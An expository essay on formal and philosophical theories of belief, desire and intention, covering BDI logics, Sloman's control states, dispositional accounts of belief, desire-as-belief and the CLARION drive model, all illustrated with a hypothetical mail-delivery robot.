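"Prefers" has a technical meaning here. The logic represents an agent's beliefs by the set of worlds she considers possible, and her preferences by a subset of those worlds. Anything true in every world she considers possible is also true in every world in the subset, so she counts as preferring everything she believes. For example, if she is sure that it will rain on Friday, she "prefers" that it will.

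This oddity matters in the case of a patient who intends to have a filling and believes that it will hurt. The roles Bratman gives intention suggest that she doesn't intend the pain. She doesn't look for ways to make the treatment hurt, she has no reason to refuse an anaesthetic, and if the treatment turns out to be painless, she won't ask the dentist to repeat it. The pain is a side effect that she expects and accepts. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call the difficulty of separating intended effects from expected side effects in a logic the "side effect or package deal problem".

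Cohen and Levesque's definition partly solves the side-effect problem. Suppose the patient believes that she will never have the filling unless the treatment hurts. In every world she prefers, she gets the filling, and in every world she considers possible, the filling comes with pain. She therefore "prefers" that the treatment will have hurt, and because she believes that it hasn't hurt yet, the pain is an achievement goal. But the goal need not be persistent. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, she stops expecting pain and drops the goal, although she believes neither that the treatment has hurt nor that it never will, so she never intended the pain.

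But suppose nobody offers an anaesthetic, and she goes on expecting pain until the filling is in and the treatment has hurt. She then keeps the goal of pain for as long as the second line requires, so the definition implies that she intended the pain after all. This is wrong, because whether she intends the pain today shouldn't depend on whether a dentist will offer her an injection tomorrow. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, accept that a trace of the problem remains in both the original theory and their own revision. Meyer and colleagues mention a repair by Su and others that changes how the logic represents preference, but then an agent who prefers "p and q" may fail to prefer p.

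The third line of the definition has its own problems. Herzig and Lorini (2009) point out in *Individual and Collective Intentionality* that it is too strong for someone who intends to get a result by asking another person to act, such as a patient who intends to get a tooth filled. Strictly speaking, the dentist fills the tooth. The line is also too weak, because it doesn't require that the agent's action *cause* the result. A man who wants sunshine and always has breakfast just before sunrise would count as intending to make the sun shine. Herzig and Lorini's solution adds the condition that the agent believes the result won't come about through others, including nature, unless he acts.

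### Singh's criticism

Munindar Singh raised three further problems, which Creel and colleagues restate and try to solve. The first concerns a theorem about persistent goals and what eventually happens. Suppose a woman has the persistent goal that it snow in her desert town. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps such a goal for ever, so she eventually drops it. By definition, she can drop it only when she believes that it has snowed or that it never will. Suppose also that she never comes to believe that it never will snow, and that she believes it has snowed only if it has. It follows that it will snow, even if she does nothing to bring this about.

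Singh's second problem is that, under Cohen and Levesque's definition, nobody can intentionally perform the same type of action twice in a row. They define intending an action as having the persistent goal of having just done it, and a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that its content is not yet true. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes that he has, so he can't intend the next swing. The third problem arises when someone pursues two intentions at once. The definition requires her to know in advance every step that leads to fulfilling an intention. If she cooks dinner while helping a child with homework, she has to know exactly how the steps of the two tasks will alternate, which few people could.

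Creel and colleagues solve the second problem by having agents intend an action together with an expected outcome. The lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke, so no two of his intentions have the same content. For the third problem, they distinguish a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes she is about to carry out an action that will succeed. They deal with the snow by assuming that an agent can't put off a commitment indefinitely. Unless she comes to believe that the goal is impossible, she will eventually form a strong intention to achieve it. The theorem now includes action, but only because of this assumption.

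In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh argues more generally that a theory of commitment should explain why it is rational for a limited agent to be committed, and that the only way to justify commitment as Cohen and Levesque define it leaves the notion empty. This objection has some force, because their definition specifies when a commitment ends but omits its purpose, which Bratman explains.

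### Rao and Georgeff's worlds

Rao and Georgeff take intention as basic. They derive their three sets of tree-shaped worlds, for belief, desire and intention, from a decision tree, in which some forks are the agent's choices and others are chance. They remove each chance fork by making a separate tree for each way it could turn out. If the mail robot doesn't know whether the lift is working, for example, there is one tree in which it works and another in which it doesn't. They assign the probabilities of these trees to the belief worlds, and the values of the paths through them to the desire worlds. After deliberation, each intention world keeps only the best path or paths. If the robot has decided on the ramp, its belief worlds still contain a branch for waiting at the lift, but its intention worlds don't.

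The branches can also represent failure. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) labels successful and failed attempts separately, so an agent can act on an intention without being certain to succeed. Under one of the paper's suggested axioms, an agent who intends a single basic action attempts it next, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Meyer and colleagues find even this strict, since an agent might reasonably do something else first.

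Branching time also helps with the Little Nell problem, in which a rescuer intends to save a girl called Nell from mortal danger. He is confident that his plan will work, so he believes she will be safe and sees no further need to save her. A logic with a single future makes it easy to confuse the belief that his plan leads to her safety with the belief that she will be safe whatever he does. With branching time, he can believe that she is safe on some branches and in danger on others, which gives him a reason to keep the intention.

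Separate sets of worlds change the result in the dentist case. If the logic requires only that the sets overlap, the patient's intention worlds may include one in which the filling is painless, even though she doesn't believe such a world is possible. She then intends the filling without intending the pain. Rao and Georgeff say this arrangement means an agent need not intend everything she believes follows from her intentions, whereas some of their stricter arrangements meet only some of their requirements. An agent must still intend whatever her intentions logically imply, so someone who intends to have a painful filling must also intend to have pain.

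The logic also lets a designer state how stubborn an agent should be. Rao and Georgeff describe three strategies, beginning with blind commitment:

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable[INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p)]

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and "inevitable" means "on every branch". If the agent intends that p will eventually come about on every branch, it keeps this intention on every branch until it believes that p is true. The other two strategies each add a second condition after the "until". A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes that p is an option, written ¬BEL(optional ◇p), where "optional" means "on at least one branch". An open-minded agent may also drop it when having p as an option is no longer one of its goals, written ¬GOAL(optional ◇p).

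A mail robot with a parcel for room 214 would behave differently under each strategy if it learned that builders had bricked up the room, or if the sender cancelled the delivery and the robot lost its goal as a result:

| Commitment | Builders have bricked up the room | The sender has cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention |
| Single-minded | Drops it | Keeps it |
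| Open-minded | Drops it | Drops it |

The open-minded robot gives up on the bricked-up room even though its formula doesn't mention options it has stopped believing in. Strong realism ties goals to believed options, so the robot loses the goal when it loses the belief.

Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has achieved what it intended, provided that no agent keeps an intention for ever. The proof resembles that of the theorem Singh criticised, because the agent must drop the intention at some time and can do so only by believing that it has succeeded. In the example of the bricked-up room, the robot will therefore one day believe that it has delivered the parcel. Rao and Georgeff describe such an agent as denying any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A designer who wants a robot to finish its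 jobs would do better to choose one of the other strategies, so that the robot can find out when it can't finish one.

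## Which states inside an agent do the words correspond to?

Rao and Georgeff's logic represents an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions by three sets of possible worlds. A mail robot, however, contains a map, a delivery list, a battery reading and some running programs, rather than sets of worlds. To say which of these are the robot's beliefs or desires, an engineer needs an account of what makes an internal state a belief or a desire.

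### Control states

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on artificial intelligence, proposed in *The Mind as a Control System* (1993) that a mind is a control system with many substates that coexist, change separately and affect one another. He contrasted this with treating the values of all a system's variables at a given moment as one overall state, which can be accurate without showing which part does what. For example, a student who hears that the library has closed changes one belief and perhaps her plan for noon, while her fear of dogs and her knowledge of French stay the same.

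A simple room thermostat has two substates of this kind: the shape of a metal strip, which bends as the room warms or cools, and the setting of a dial, which stays where the owner puts it. The strip's shape is belief-like because the room's temperature causes it, and if the two don't match, the error is in the strip. The dial setting is desire-like because the temperature doesn't change it, and when the room is colder than the setting, the heating comes on and warms the room. Each can change without the other, but the effect of each depends on the other. For example, a strip position that turns on the heating when the dial is at 20 degrees leaves it off when the dial is at 15.

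Sloman's proposal also includes imagination-like and plan-like states. Suppose the mail robot works out what it would do if the lift broke down. Its planner copies the map and marks the lift as broken on the copy. The copy has the same format as the real map, but the planner caused the change, whereas a sensor would normally cause a change in the real map. The copy also has different effects, because the robot uses it to compare routes but doesn't warn anyone about the lift. If a programming error wrote the copy over the real map, the same data would become a false belief.

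A plan-like state comes from planning, learning or a programmer, and produces a sequence of actions when something activates it. The robot's routine for leaving the building during a fire may sit unused for years. It doesn't indicate whether there is a fire or make the robot want to leave.

On this account, a state is belief-like because of its causes and effects. Philosophers call the general idea functionalism, and Crane and Farkas (2022) describe a well-known version by Jerry Fodor in *The Limits of the Doxastic*. In Fodor's metaphor, a representation counts as a belief if it is in the "belief box", and a box counts as the belief box because of the role its contents play. The sentence "the mail is in room 214" could also go in a desire box, in which case the agent would try to get the mail there.

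Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz gave more careful definitions in a 2003 manuscript, *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes*:

- A desire-like state has the function of getting the system to act so as to keep or change some condition, either in its surroundings or in the system itself.
- A belief-like state has the function of supplying information that could help one or more desire-like states to do their work.

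A definition based on function allows for breakdowns. If the thermostat's strip jams, the room no longer affects it, but its function is still to register the temperature, so it remains belief-like and is now wrong. If the definition covered only what actually causes the strip's state, it would be hard to explain what the strip was wrong about.

The definition of a belief-like state also depends on the definition of a desire-like state. People can get information from a wall thermometer, but it has no belief-like states because nothing in it is desire-like. The log that the mail robot keeps for its technicians isn't belief-like either, however accurate it is, because the robot can't use it to pursue any of its own goals.

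The manuscript uses the categories "belief-like" and "desire-like" broadly. Belief-like states include percepts and memories as well as beliefs, and desire-like states include preferences, pleasures, pains, attitudes, moods, goals and intentions. English speakers wouldn't call a toothache a desire, but it is desire-like in that it moves people to get the tooth treated. The suffix "-like" also leaves open whether a simple device such as a thermostat has actual desires.

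### States that act by changing other states

Some control states have little direct effect on behaviour. Sloman describes a control hierarchy in which lasting, general states, such as attitudes and personality traits, work by creating, strengthening or suppressing more specific ones. For example, a father's love for his daughter rarely makes him act directly. When he hears of an accident on her road, his love produces a wish to phone her, and that wish makes him call. States high in the hierarchy tend to last longer and to be harder to change than the wishes they produce.

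An engineer could give the mail robot a simple version of this with a number called "caution", which sets the charge at which low-power mode begins and the top speed in long corridors. Raising the number doesn't directly move the robot, but over the next week the robot drives more slowly and goes to its charger earlier. The number is desire-like under the 2003 definition, which covers states that act on the system itself.

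The engineer has changed neither the robot's goals nor its information about the battery. An onlooker might still say that the robot wants power more than it used to, or that it believes its battery has got worse, and either explanation would predict its early trips to the charger. But someone who wanted to reverse the change would not find it by looking for a stored want or belief.

### Stored facts and derivable ones

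Beliefs raise a different problem of matching, because there are far more of them than any agent could store. Sydney believes that there is beer in her fridge. Suppose she has stored this fact and three others: the fridge is in the kitchen, the kitchen is in her flat, and the flat is in Leeds. If she also knows that whatever is inside one thing is inside anything that contains it, she can work out six more:

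- The beer is in the kitchen, in the flat and in Leeds.
- The fridge is in the flat and in Leeds.
- The kitchen is in Leeds.

With *n* stored facts in such a chain, she can derive *n*(*n* − 1)/2 others, so a hundred stored facts would give her 4,950 more. A single stored fact about a number can give her infinitely many. If she has stored that there are exactly six bottles, she can infer that there are fewer than seven, fewer than eight, and so on.

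If somebody asked Sydney whether there was any beer in Leeds, she would say yes at once, and it would be odd to say that she had only just come to believe it. People who think of beliefs as stored representations therefore distinguish explicit beliefs, which an agent has stored, from implicit ones, which it can easily derive. The derivation has to be easy because a pupil who has learned the axioms of school geometry doesn't yet believe every theorem that follows from them.

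There is no obvious point at which a derivation becomes too hard for its conclusion to count as a belief. Whether a machine believes something depends on its inference program as well as its database. A robot that stored Sydney's four facts but had no rule about containers could not infer whether the beer was in the kitchen.

Two robots can also give the same answers from different stores. Suppose one robot stores the four facts and derives the other six when it needs them, while a second stores all ten. Both then learn that the flat is just over the city boundary, in Bradford. Once the first robot corrects one entry, all its answers are right. If the second corrects only that entry, it has the right city for the flat but still tells guests that the beer is in Leeds.

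### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

An alternative is to define belief by what a person is disposed to do, think and feel, without mentioning a store. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) compares believing something to having a personality trait. A hot-tempered man tends to respond angrily to small provocations and to cool down slowly after a quarrel, and being hot-tempered is just fitting such a pattern well enough.

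Schwitzgebel calls the pattern of dispositions for a belief its dispositional stereotype. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes behaviour, such as looking there when one wants a beer or offering one to a thirsty guest; experiences, such as surprise on finding the fridge empty; and inferences, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Circumstances can also excuse a failure to show one of them. If Joe denies having beer because he is stingy with it, this doesn't count against his believing that he has some.

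Derivable beliefs cause no special difficulty for this account, since a readiness to draw obvious conclusions is part of the pattern. The account also deals well with people who only partly fit a stereotype. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ellen studied Spanish at school and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats words like "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man. It is fair to say that she believes the rule if the question is which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but not if the question is whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation.

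Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his excuses. A single level of confidence, such as 60%, doesn't describe her, because she is quite sure in some situations that he doesn't smoke and quite sure in others that he does. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

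A defender of storage doesn't have to accept that. Crane and Farkas report that Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum explain such mismatches by "fragmentation". On this view, Geraldine has stored both "he smokes" and "he doesn't smoke" in separate parts of her memory, and different situations call up different parts. If so, a reminder of the bloodshot eyes could change her answer, even over lunch. Schwitzgebel's account also allows for this change but doesn't by itself explain why it would happen.

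Storage also explains why the dispositions usually occur together. If Sydney drinks the last beer, she stops offering it, expecting to see it and inferring that there is beer in the house, all at once. A single stored fact that several processes use would produce this pattern. Schwitzgebel relies on the pattern, since belief stereotypes would be useless without it, but he doesn't try to explain it. He also presents his account as a supplement to theories of representation and is willing to use either as an idealization, depending on the purpose.

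An engineer needs both, because she can use the stereotype to test a robot but not to work out how to build one that passes. For example, a robot that believes there is beer in the fridge should fetch it from there, answer questions about it and change its plans if the fridge turns out to be empty. Schwitzgebel also includes felt surprise in the stereotype, so a robot that feels nothing could match it only in part, even if it passed every behavioural test.

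In *The Nature of Believing*, Hunter argues that to believe something is to be in a position to act, think and feel in the light of a possibility. He rejects both the view that a person has a store of beliefs and the view that believing is a disposition. On his account, we can count the things a person believes but not her "believings" of them, and he thinks owning is similar. If Ingrid owns twenty books, nothing about ownership settles whether she is in twenty states of owning or in one.

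Sydney's ten beliefs illustrate the point, because the number ten came from counting propositions and was the same for the robot with four database entries and the robot with ten. But one can also count, copy and delete the entries themselves. Hunter's argument gives a good reason not to call each entry a belief, but it leaves open which entries a robot needs to act on what it has learned.

### Where intention falls

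The 2003 manuscript lists intentions as desire-like. The student's intention to be at the Tanner library at noon does lead her to act, but it also stores what she decided and, once she has chosen a bus, a plan.

Parts of an intention have the direction of fit of a belief. If someone plans to take the 11:40 bus and the company has withdrawn it, she has to correct the plan. She also uses her intention as information, such as when she tells a friend where to find her.

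Perhaps we should treat her intention as several substates that work together: a goal, a record that she has settled on it, a recipe for reaching it, and a belief about where she will be. These can change separately, as we would expect from Sloman's proposal. She might forget which bus to take and still be set on going. If the traffic is bad, she may stop believing that she will arrive by noon but keep trying. A friend who has decided to stay at home may know the same bus route, so the recipe alone isn't an intention.

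A programmer could put all four into one record and call it an intention. She could also call the whole record desire-like, because its overall function is to get the agent to the library, although some of its fields supply information to the rest of the program. That label would be correct but not very informative, because a sudden craving for chocolate is also desire-like but has neither the plan nor the resistance to reconsideration that Bratman regarded as characteristic of intention.

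### States that do both jobs

A shopper can use a grocery list as a guide to what to buy or as a record of what she has bought. The list has the direction of fit of a desire in the first use and of a belief in the second. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, calls these uses directive and descriptive, and proposes that some representations are both at once. She named them after the pushmi-pullyu, an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

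An early model of the mail robot might have a battery flag that is either up or down. Low voltage raises the flag, the raised flag starts the drive to the charger, and no other component reads it. The flag both indicates that the battery is low and directs the robot to recharge. It can fail in either role, since it can go up when the battery is full, or go up without the robot reaching the charger.

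Under the 2003 definitions, the flag is desire-like because its function is to get the robot to charge. It is harder to say whether the flag is also belief-like, because it carries information about the battery but has no separate desire-like state to inform. Suppose a later model stores the charge as a percentage. The route finder reads the percentage to rule out distant floors, and the delivery program reads it before accepting a job. The stored percentage serves several goals and doesn't trigger any one action by itself, so it is clearly belief-like. The two models differ in how many other components can use the information, and for what purposes.

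Millikan gives a related reason for thinking pushmi-pullyu representations are more basic than beliefs and desires. An animal can use a purely descriptive representation only by combining it with a goal, and a purely directive one only by combining it with facts. Both require some practical inference. An animal that can't make such inferences can still benefit from a state that links a circumstance directly to a response.

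In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that the proposal would make every representation pushmi-pullyu when combined with teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain a representation's meaning in terms of its biological function. In Millikan's version, one mechanism produces a representation and another uses it to perform some task. If having such a task is enough to give a representation directive content, then even an ordinary belief has directive content, since something must use it. Artiga thinks that including every representation would undermine much of the reason for introducing the category.

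One could reply that the category doesn't depend on teleosemantics. On any theory of meaning, the robot with the flag can use the information that its battery is low only for charging, while the robot with the percentage can use it for other things too. If teleosemantics can't account for this difference, that may be a fault in teleosemantics.

Crane and Farkas doubt that the states of human beings divide more cleanly into beliefs and desires, even though humans can combine facts with goals. They discuss Juliet, a white professor invented by Schwitzgebel, who sincerely says that the races are equal in intelligence but treats her students in ways that suggest otherwise. Philosophers have mostly asked what Juliet believes. Crane and Farkas point out that she may just prefer the company of white students, which would be objectionable but wouldn't require a belief that other students are less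 intelligent. They add that her dispositions may not settle which description is correct.

Crane and Farkas hold that unconscious dispositions need not come already sorted into beliefs and desires. When people call one of their own states a belief or a desire, they construct a simplified model of it, much as a scientist simplifies a complicated system. For example, someone who wants a drink but can't say which may try two and feel that she had wanted the second all along. She may have wanted exactly that drink, or it may have satisfied a vaguer desire, and Crane and Farkas think there need not be a fact about which.

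This plausibly describes many human cases, but it doesn't show that an architecture can do without the distinction between informing and driving. An engineer can inspect the robot's battery percentage and see which programs read it. But the argument does give her a reason not to assume that a brain stores information and motives separately just because her robot does.

### Could a desire be a belief?

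Some philosophers hold that desires are a kind of belief. In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer objects to two versions of this view. On the first, Nora's desire to drink tea is her belief that drinking tea is good. On the second, which Alex Gregory defends, it is her belief that she has a normative reason to drink tea, meaning that something really counts in favour of doing so.

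The thesis that a desire is a belief about one's reasons is attractive because it explains how a desire can make an action intelligible. A man who stands in the rain every evening counting buses seems irrational until he explains that he wants to know whether the timetable is accurate. His explanation works if his desire is a belief that he has a reason to count buses. It is unclear why mentioning the desire would make his behaviour more sensible if it were only an inner push, like a twitch.

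McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, replies that another view explains this equally well. On that view, desiring something involves its *appearing* valuable, much as a stick half under water appears bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a third slice of cake can still tempt someone who is sure she has no reason to eat it. McCormack argues that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence, and the cake example seems to support this.

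Animals are a further difficulty, since a dog can want its dinner without having beliefs about normative reasons. Gregory answers that the capacity to reason transforms human mental life, so human desires need not be continuous with a dog's. The thesis may then still hold for people, but it doesn't explain the dog's state, and a simple robot is more like a dog than a person.

The philosopher David Lewis attacked a related thesis with decision theory. As Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, state it, a rational agent desires something to the extent that she believes it to be good. Let T be the proposition that Nora will have tea this afternoon, and G the proposition that her having tea would be good. Write C for her degrees of belief and V for the strength of her desires, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis then says:

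V(T) = C(G)

Lewis used evidential decision theory, which calculates V(T) by averaging the value of the different ways in which T could come true, each weighted by its probability given T. When Nora learns that T is true, these weights stay the same, and so does V(T). But her degree of belief in G becomes C(G | T), the probability of G given T. If the thesis holds both before and after she learns T, it follows that:

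C(G) = C(G | T)

In other words, whether Nora will have tea must be irrelevant to whether having it would be good. But some things she could learn would make one relevant to the other. Suppose she starts with all four combinations of true and false equally likely for these two claims. A friend who knows the facts tells her only that at least one of the claims is true, and later she learns that she will have tea.

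| | At first | After the friend's remark | After learning T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tea, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| No tea, though it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| No tea, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Degree of belief that tea would be good** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

According to the thesis, the strength of Nora's desire falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when she learns that she will have tea, but the decision theory says it can't change at that point. A rational agent would therefore have to violate one or the other.

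In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replaces the thesis with one consistent with decision theory: a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness. If tea has a goodness of 1 when it is good and 0 when it isn't, its expected goodness over the cases in which Nora has tea is 1/2 in all three columns. So her desire can still depend on her beliefs about goodness without equalling her confidence that tea would be good.

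Hájek and Pettit propose another way to avoid the contradiction, which they call the indexicality loophole. The word "here" refers to different places depending on where the speaker is. If what counts as good similarly depends partly on the agent's state of mind, then "tea would be good" may express one proposition before Nora learns something and another afterwards. The last row of the table would then compare her confidence in different propositions, and the contradiction would disappear. Campbell, in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, rejects the argument outright, saying that it needs an assumption which Lewis's own principles show to be false.

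Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't directly refute Gregory. *Desire Expectation Invariance* points out that Lewis's thesis relates a rational agent's desires to her beliefs about the good without claiming that the two are the same attitude. A defender of Gregory's view could also say that the strength of a desire matches how weighty the agent thinks the reason is, rather than how confident she is that there is one. Nora may be certain that she has a reason to drink tea but think it is a very weak one.

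Suppose an engineer accepts Gregory's view and gives the mail robot a table of reasons, with entries such as "there is a strong reason to deliver the parcel for room 214". If the planner looks up the strongest reason and searches for a way to act on it, the entries get the robot to deliver parcels, so they are desire-like under the 2003 definition. They are also descriptive, because an entry is mistaken if the sender has cancelled the delivery. But if the table is read only by a program that answers visitors' questions, the robot can list strong reasons to deliver the parcel without ever delivering it.

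## How does a need become a goal?

A mail robot with an almost empty battery needs power even if none of its components has registered that the battery is low. "Need" here describes the robot's situation, so listing everything a robot needs does not yet give it any goals.

### Needs, sensors and goals

In the manuscript where they define belief-like and desire-like states, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz also treat "X needs Y" as short for "in context C, X needs Y for P(X)". P(X) is something that might be true of X, such as that it survives or finishes its round, and Y is necessary for P(X) in that context. For example, the mail robot needs a charged battery to deliver its mail on a normal working day, but not to hold a door open with its weight. It wouldn't need one for deliveries in a building with powered rails in the floor.

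Under this definition, something can have a need without having a goal. A wooden fence needs paint if it is to last another ten winters. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it, and they had no goal of getting any.

Having a need, sensing it and storing a representation of what to do about it are three separate things. A robot whose wheel bearings are drying out needs oil but may have no sensor that detects this. If a robot's low battery only lights a lamp, the robot senses the need to recharge but has no goal of recharging. A fully charged robot with a faulty sensor can have the goal of recharging without needing to.

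Sloman and his co-authors also distinguish need sensors from fact sensors. A need sensor's function is to detect an unmet need and start something that will meet it. A fact sensor supplies information that the agent can use for many purposes. Which kind a sensor is depends on what the rest of the agent does with its signal, so the same voltmeter is a need sensor when it raises the early mail robot's charging flag and a fact sensor when it supplies the later model's battery percentage.

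Control is direct when the sensor's signal itself starts the action, as the flag did. It is mediated when the signal first produces an intermediate state, such as a goal, which other processes can examine before the robot acts.

Turning a need into a stored goal can help a robot when the signal of that need is intermittent. Battery voltage, for example, sags while the motors draw current and recovers when they stop. A robot controlled directly by this voltage might turn towards the charger when the voltage drops, stop at a closed door, and go back to its deliveries as the voltage recovers, until the next drop. If the first drop creates a stored goal, the robot can keep heading for the charger after the voltage recovers. It can also plan a route, wait for a free charger or deliver a parcel on the way.

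A stored goal can also outlast the need that led to it. Suppose that, to recharge, the robot has formed the further goals of taking the lift and getting a porter to unlock it. If a technician then swaps the battery, neither goal serves the need for power any more, but both may remain in memory. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, suggest that an agent could keep something like an index of which actions serve which goals. When a goal is no longer needed, the agent can use the index to find the actions that depended on it and consider dropping them.

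Some derived goals never serve a need. For example, a robot may set off for a charger that it wrongly believes is working. In other cases, the mechanism that produces the goals serves a need only on average. A liking for sweet things helps people find energy-rich food, but it also makes them want diet drinks, which contain almost no energy.

### What a hungry rat has to learn

Experiments by the psychologist Bernard Balleine, who developed this line of work with Anthony Dickinson, suggest that rats have to learn something before hunger makes them value food as a goal.

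In experiments published in 1992, Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food that was new to them. He then made some of them hungry and gave them the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats therefore couldn't find out during the test how good the food was when they were hungry, and had to rely on what they had already learned.

Rats that learned to press a lever for food while well fed, and were then made hungry, pressed no more than rats that were still well fed. They pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry, outside the lever sessions. Likewise, rats that trained while hungry and then ate their fill kept pressing as if they were still hungry, unless they had previously eaten the food when full.

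Hungry rats went more often to the tray where the food used to arrive, even if they had never eaten that food while hungry. On the usual interpretation, going to the tray is a conditioned response to the signs of food, and hunger strengthens it directly. Pressing the lever, by contrast, depends on the value the rat has learned to give the food, and hunger changes that value only after the rat has eaten the food while hungry. Balleine and Dickinson call this process incentive learning.

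This step is easy to miss because an adult rat has eaten its ordinary food many times, both hungry and full. The interpretation also assumes that lever pressing reflects what the rat values, which researchers infer from how sensitive pressing is to its outcome. But the results show that the same hunger can affect two kinds of behaviour by different routes, and that a single "wants food" variable could not predict both.

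A robot built like these rats would drive towards a charger in plain view when its battery was low. But it wouldn't give any extra weight to a plan for reaching a charger on another floor until it had recharged at least once with a low battery. An engineer would probably prefer to program in the value of recharging on a low battery before the robot was first used. Evolution couldn't build in the value of every food that a rat might come across.

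### The robot nursemaid

In Beaudoin and Sloman's design, the programmer supplies the link between each need and its goal. They describe a nursery of robot babies that can fall into ditches, fall ill or run out of charge, and start hitting one another when overcrowded. Simple robot nannies watch the babies and carry them about. The "nursemaid", an immobile machine outside the nursery, receives the nannies' signals and sends them instructions.

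When a nanny detects that a baby's charge has fallen below a threshold, it sends a signal giving the baby's identity, position and remaining charge. The lower the charge, the more intense the signal, and this intensity is the basis for what Beaudoin and Sloman call insistence, a quick estimate of how important and urgent the matter is. A filter compares the insistence with a second threshold, which rises when the nursemaid is busy with something important. If the signal gets through, the nursemaid can form the goal of getting the baby to the recharge point, then assess that goal and plan for it.

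In the sample scenario, the nursemaid starts with two problems, an overcrowded area 2 and a baby with a low battery. It first has a nanny carry a baby out of area 2. It has just turned to the low battery when its monitoring, which runs in parallel, detects that an older baby is missing. This produces an intense signal that interrupts the nursemaid, which then asks every nanny for a view of its area and sets itself a reminder to send out a search if the baby doesn't turn up. It then returns to the earlier problem and orders a nanny to take the baby with the low battery to the recharge point in area 4. Since this could overcrowd area 4, it has another baby moved out.

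Meanwhile, a second baby is also low on charge, and the nursemaid does nothing about it. The second baby's need hasn't led to a goal.

The filter exists because the nursemaid can't plan for everything at once, and even working out which problems deserve a plan takes time. Assessing each signal thoroughly would use up the time the filter is supposed to save, so it has to work from a rough estimate and will sometimes block a signal that mattered more than the current task. Beaudoin and Sloman accept these mistakes and regard human attention as similarly fallible.

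The nursemaid also has a separate disposition to look after each baby, rather than a single highest goal from which all its others derive. These dispositions can conflict. The 1991 paper proposes a program that Beaudoin was still writing, so it explains how the parts should fit together but gives no results on how well such a nursemaid would do.

### Drives and goals in CLARION

CLARION, a cognitive architecture developed by Ron Sun, puts "drives" between needs and goals. According to *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), the situation and the agent's own propensities activate drives. One subsystem then selects a goal that would help to satisfy those drives, and another selects an action that suits the goal and the situation.

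An agent can have several drives active at once, but it pursues only one goal at a time. Drives are also vaguer than goals; hunger, for example, is a drive, while finding food is a goal. According to *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture*, an agent starts with some physiological and social drives and acquires others. It can generate explicit goals from these drives as situations arise.

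Wilson, Sun and Lynch (2012), in *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, give this general formula for the strength of a drive:

drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The deficit is how much the agent lacks, or how sensitive it is to a lack. The stimulus measures how relevant the current situation is to the drive, so hunger is stronger near food. The gain sets how much the drive counts in a particular agent, and the baseline is the drive's strength when nothing stimulates it.

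Because the formula multiplies stimulus by deficit, a starving agent with no food in sight would have only its baseline hunger. For food, Wilson and colleagues therefore use a version with a minimum:

drive strength = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

The strength of a goal is the sum of the drive strengths, each multiplied by the goal's relevance to that drive:

goal strength = Σ (relevance × drive strength)

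Suppose an engineer uses the food formula for the mail robot's battery. The deficit is the fraction of charge missing, and the stimulus runs from 0, when the charger is far away, to 1, when the robot is beside it. The robot also has a drive to deliver mail, which she fixes at 0.40 while there is mail in the tray.

She gives the goal "recharge" a relevance of 1 to the power drive and 0.1 to the delivery drive, because a charged robot can deliver the mail later. Its strength is therefore the strength of the power drive plus 0.04. The current goal, "finish the round", gets 0.40 from the delivery drive and nothing from the power drive. It also gets a bonus, which Wilson and colleagues recommend so that an agent doesn't keep switching between goals. If the bonus is 0.10, the robot will create a recharging goal when that goal's strength exceeds 0.50. (CLARION can also choose goals at random, with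 better odds for stronger ones, but here the strongest always wins.)

The table gives the strength of "recharge" at four moments, first with the minimum factor of 0.30 from the food example and then with 0.60:

| Where the robot is | Charge | Stimulus | Strength with 0.30 | Strength with 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the charger | 70% | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Far end of the building | 40% | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
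| Beside the charger | 40% | 0.9 | **0.55** | **0.55** |
| Far end of the building | 15% | 0.1 | 0.28 | **0.52** |

In the third row, for example, the deficit is 0.60, so the power drive is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.60, or 0.51, and the goal's strength is 0.55. The robot creates a recharging goal.

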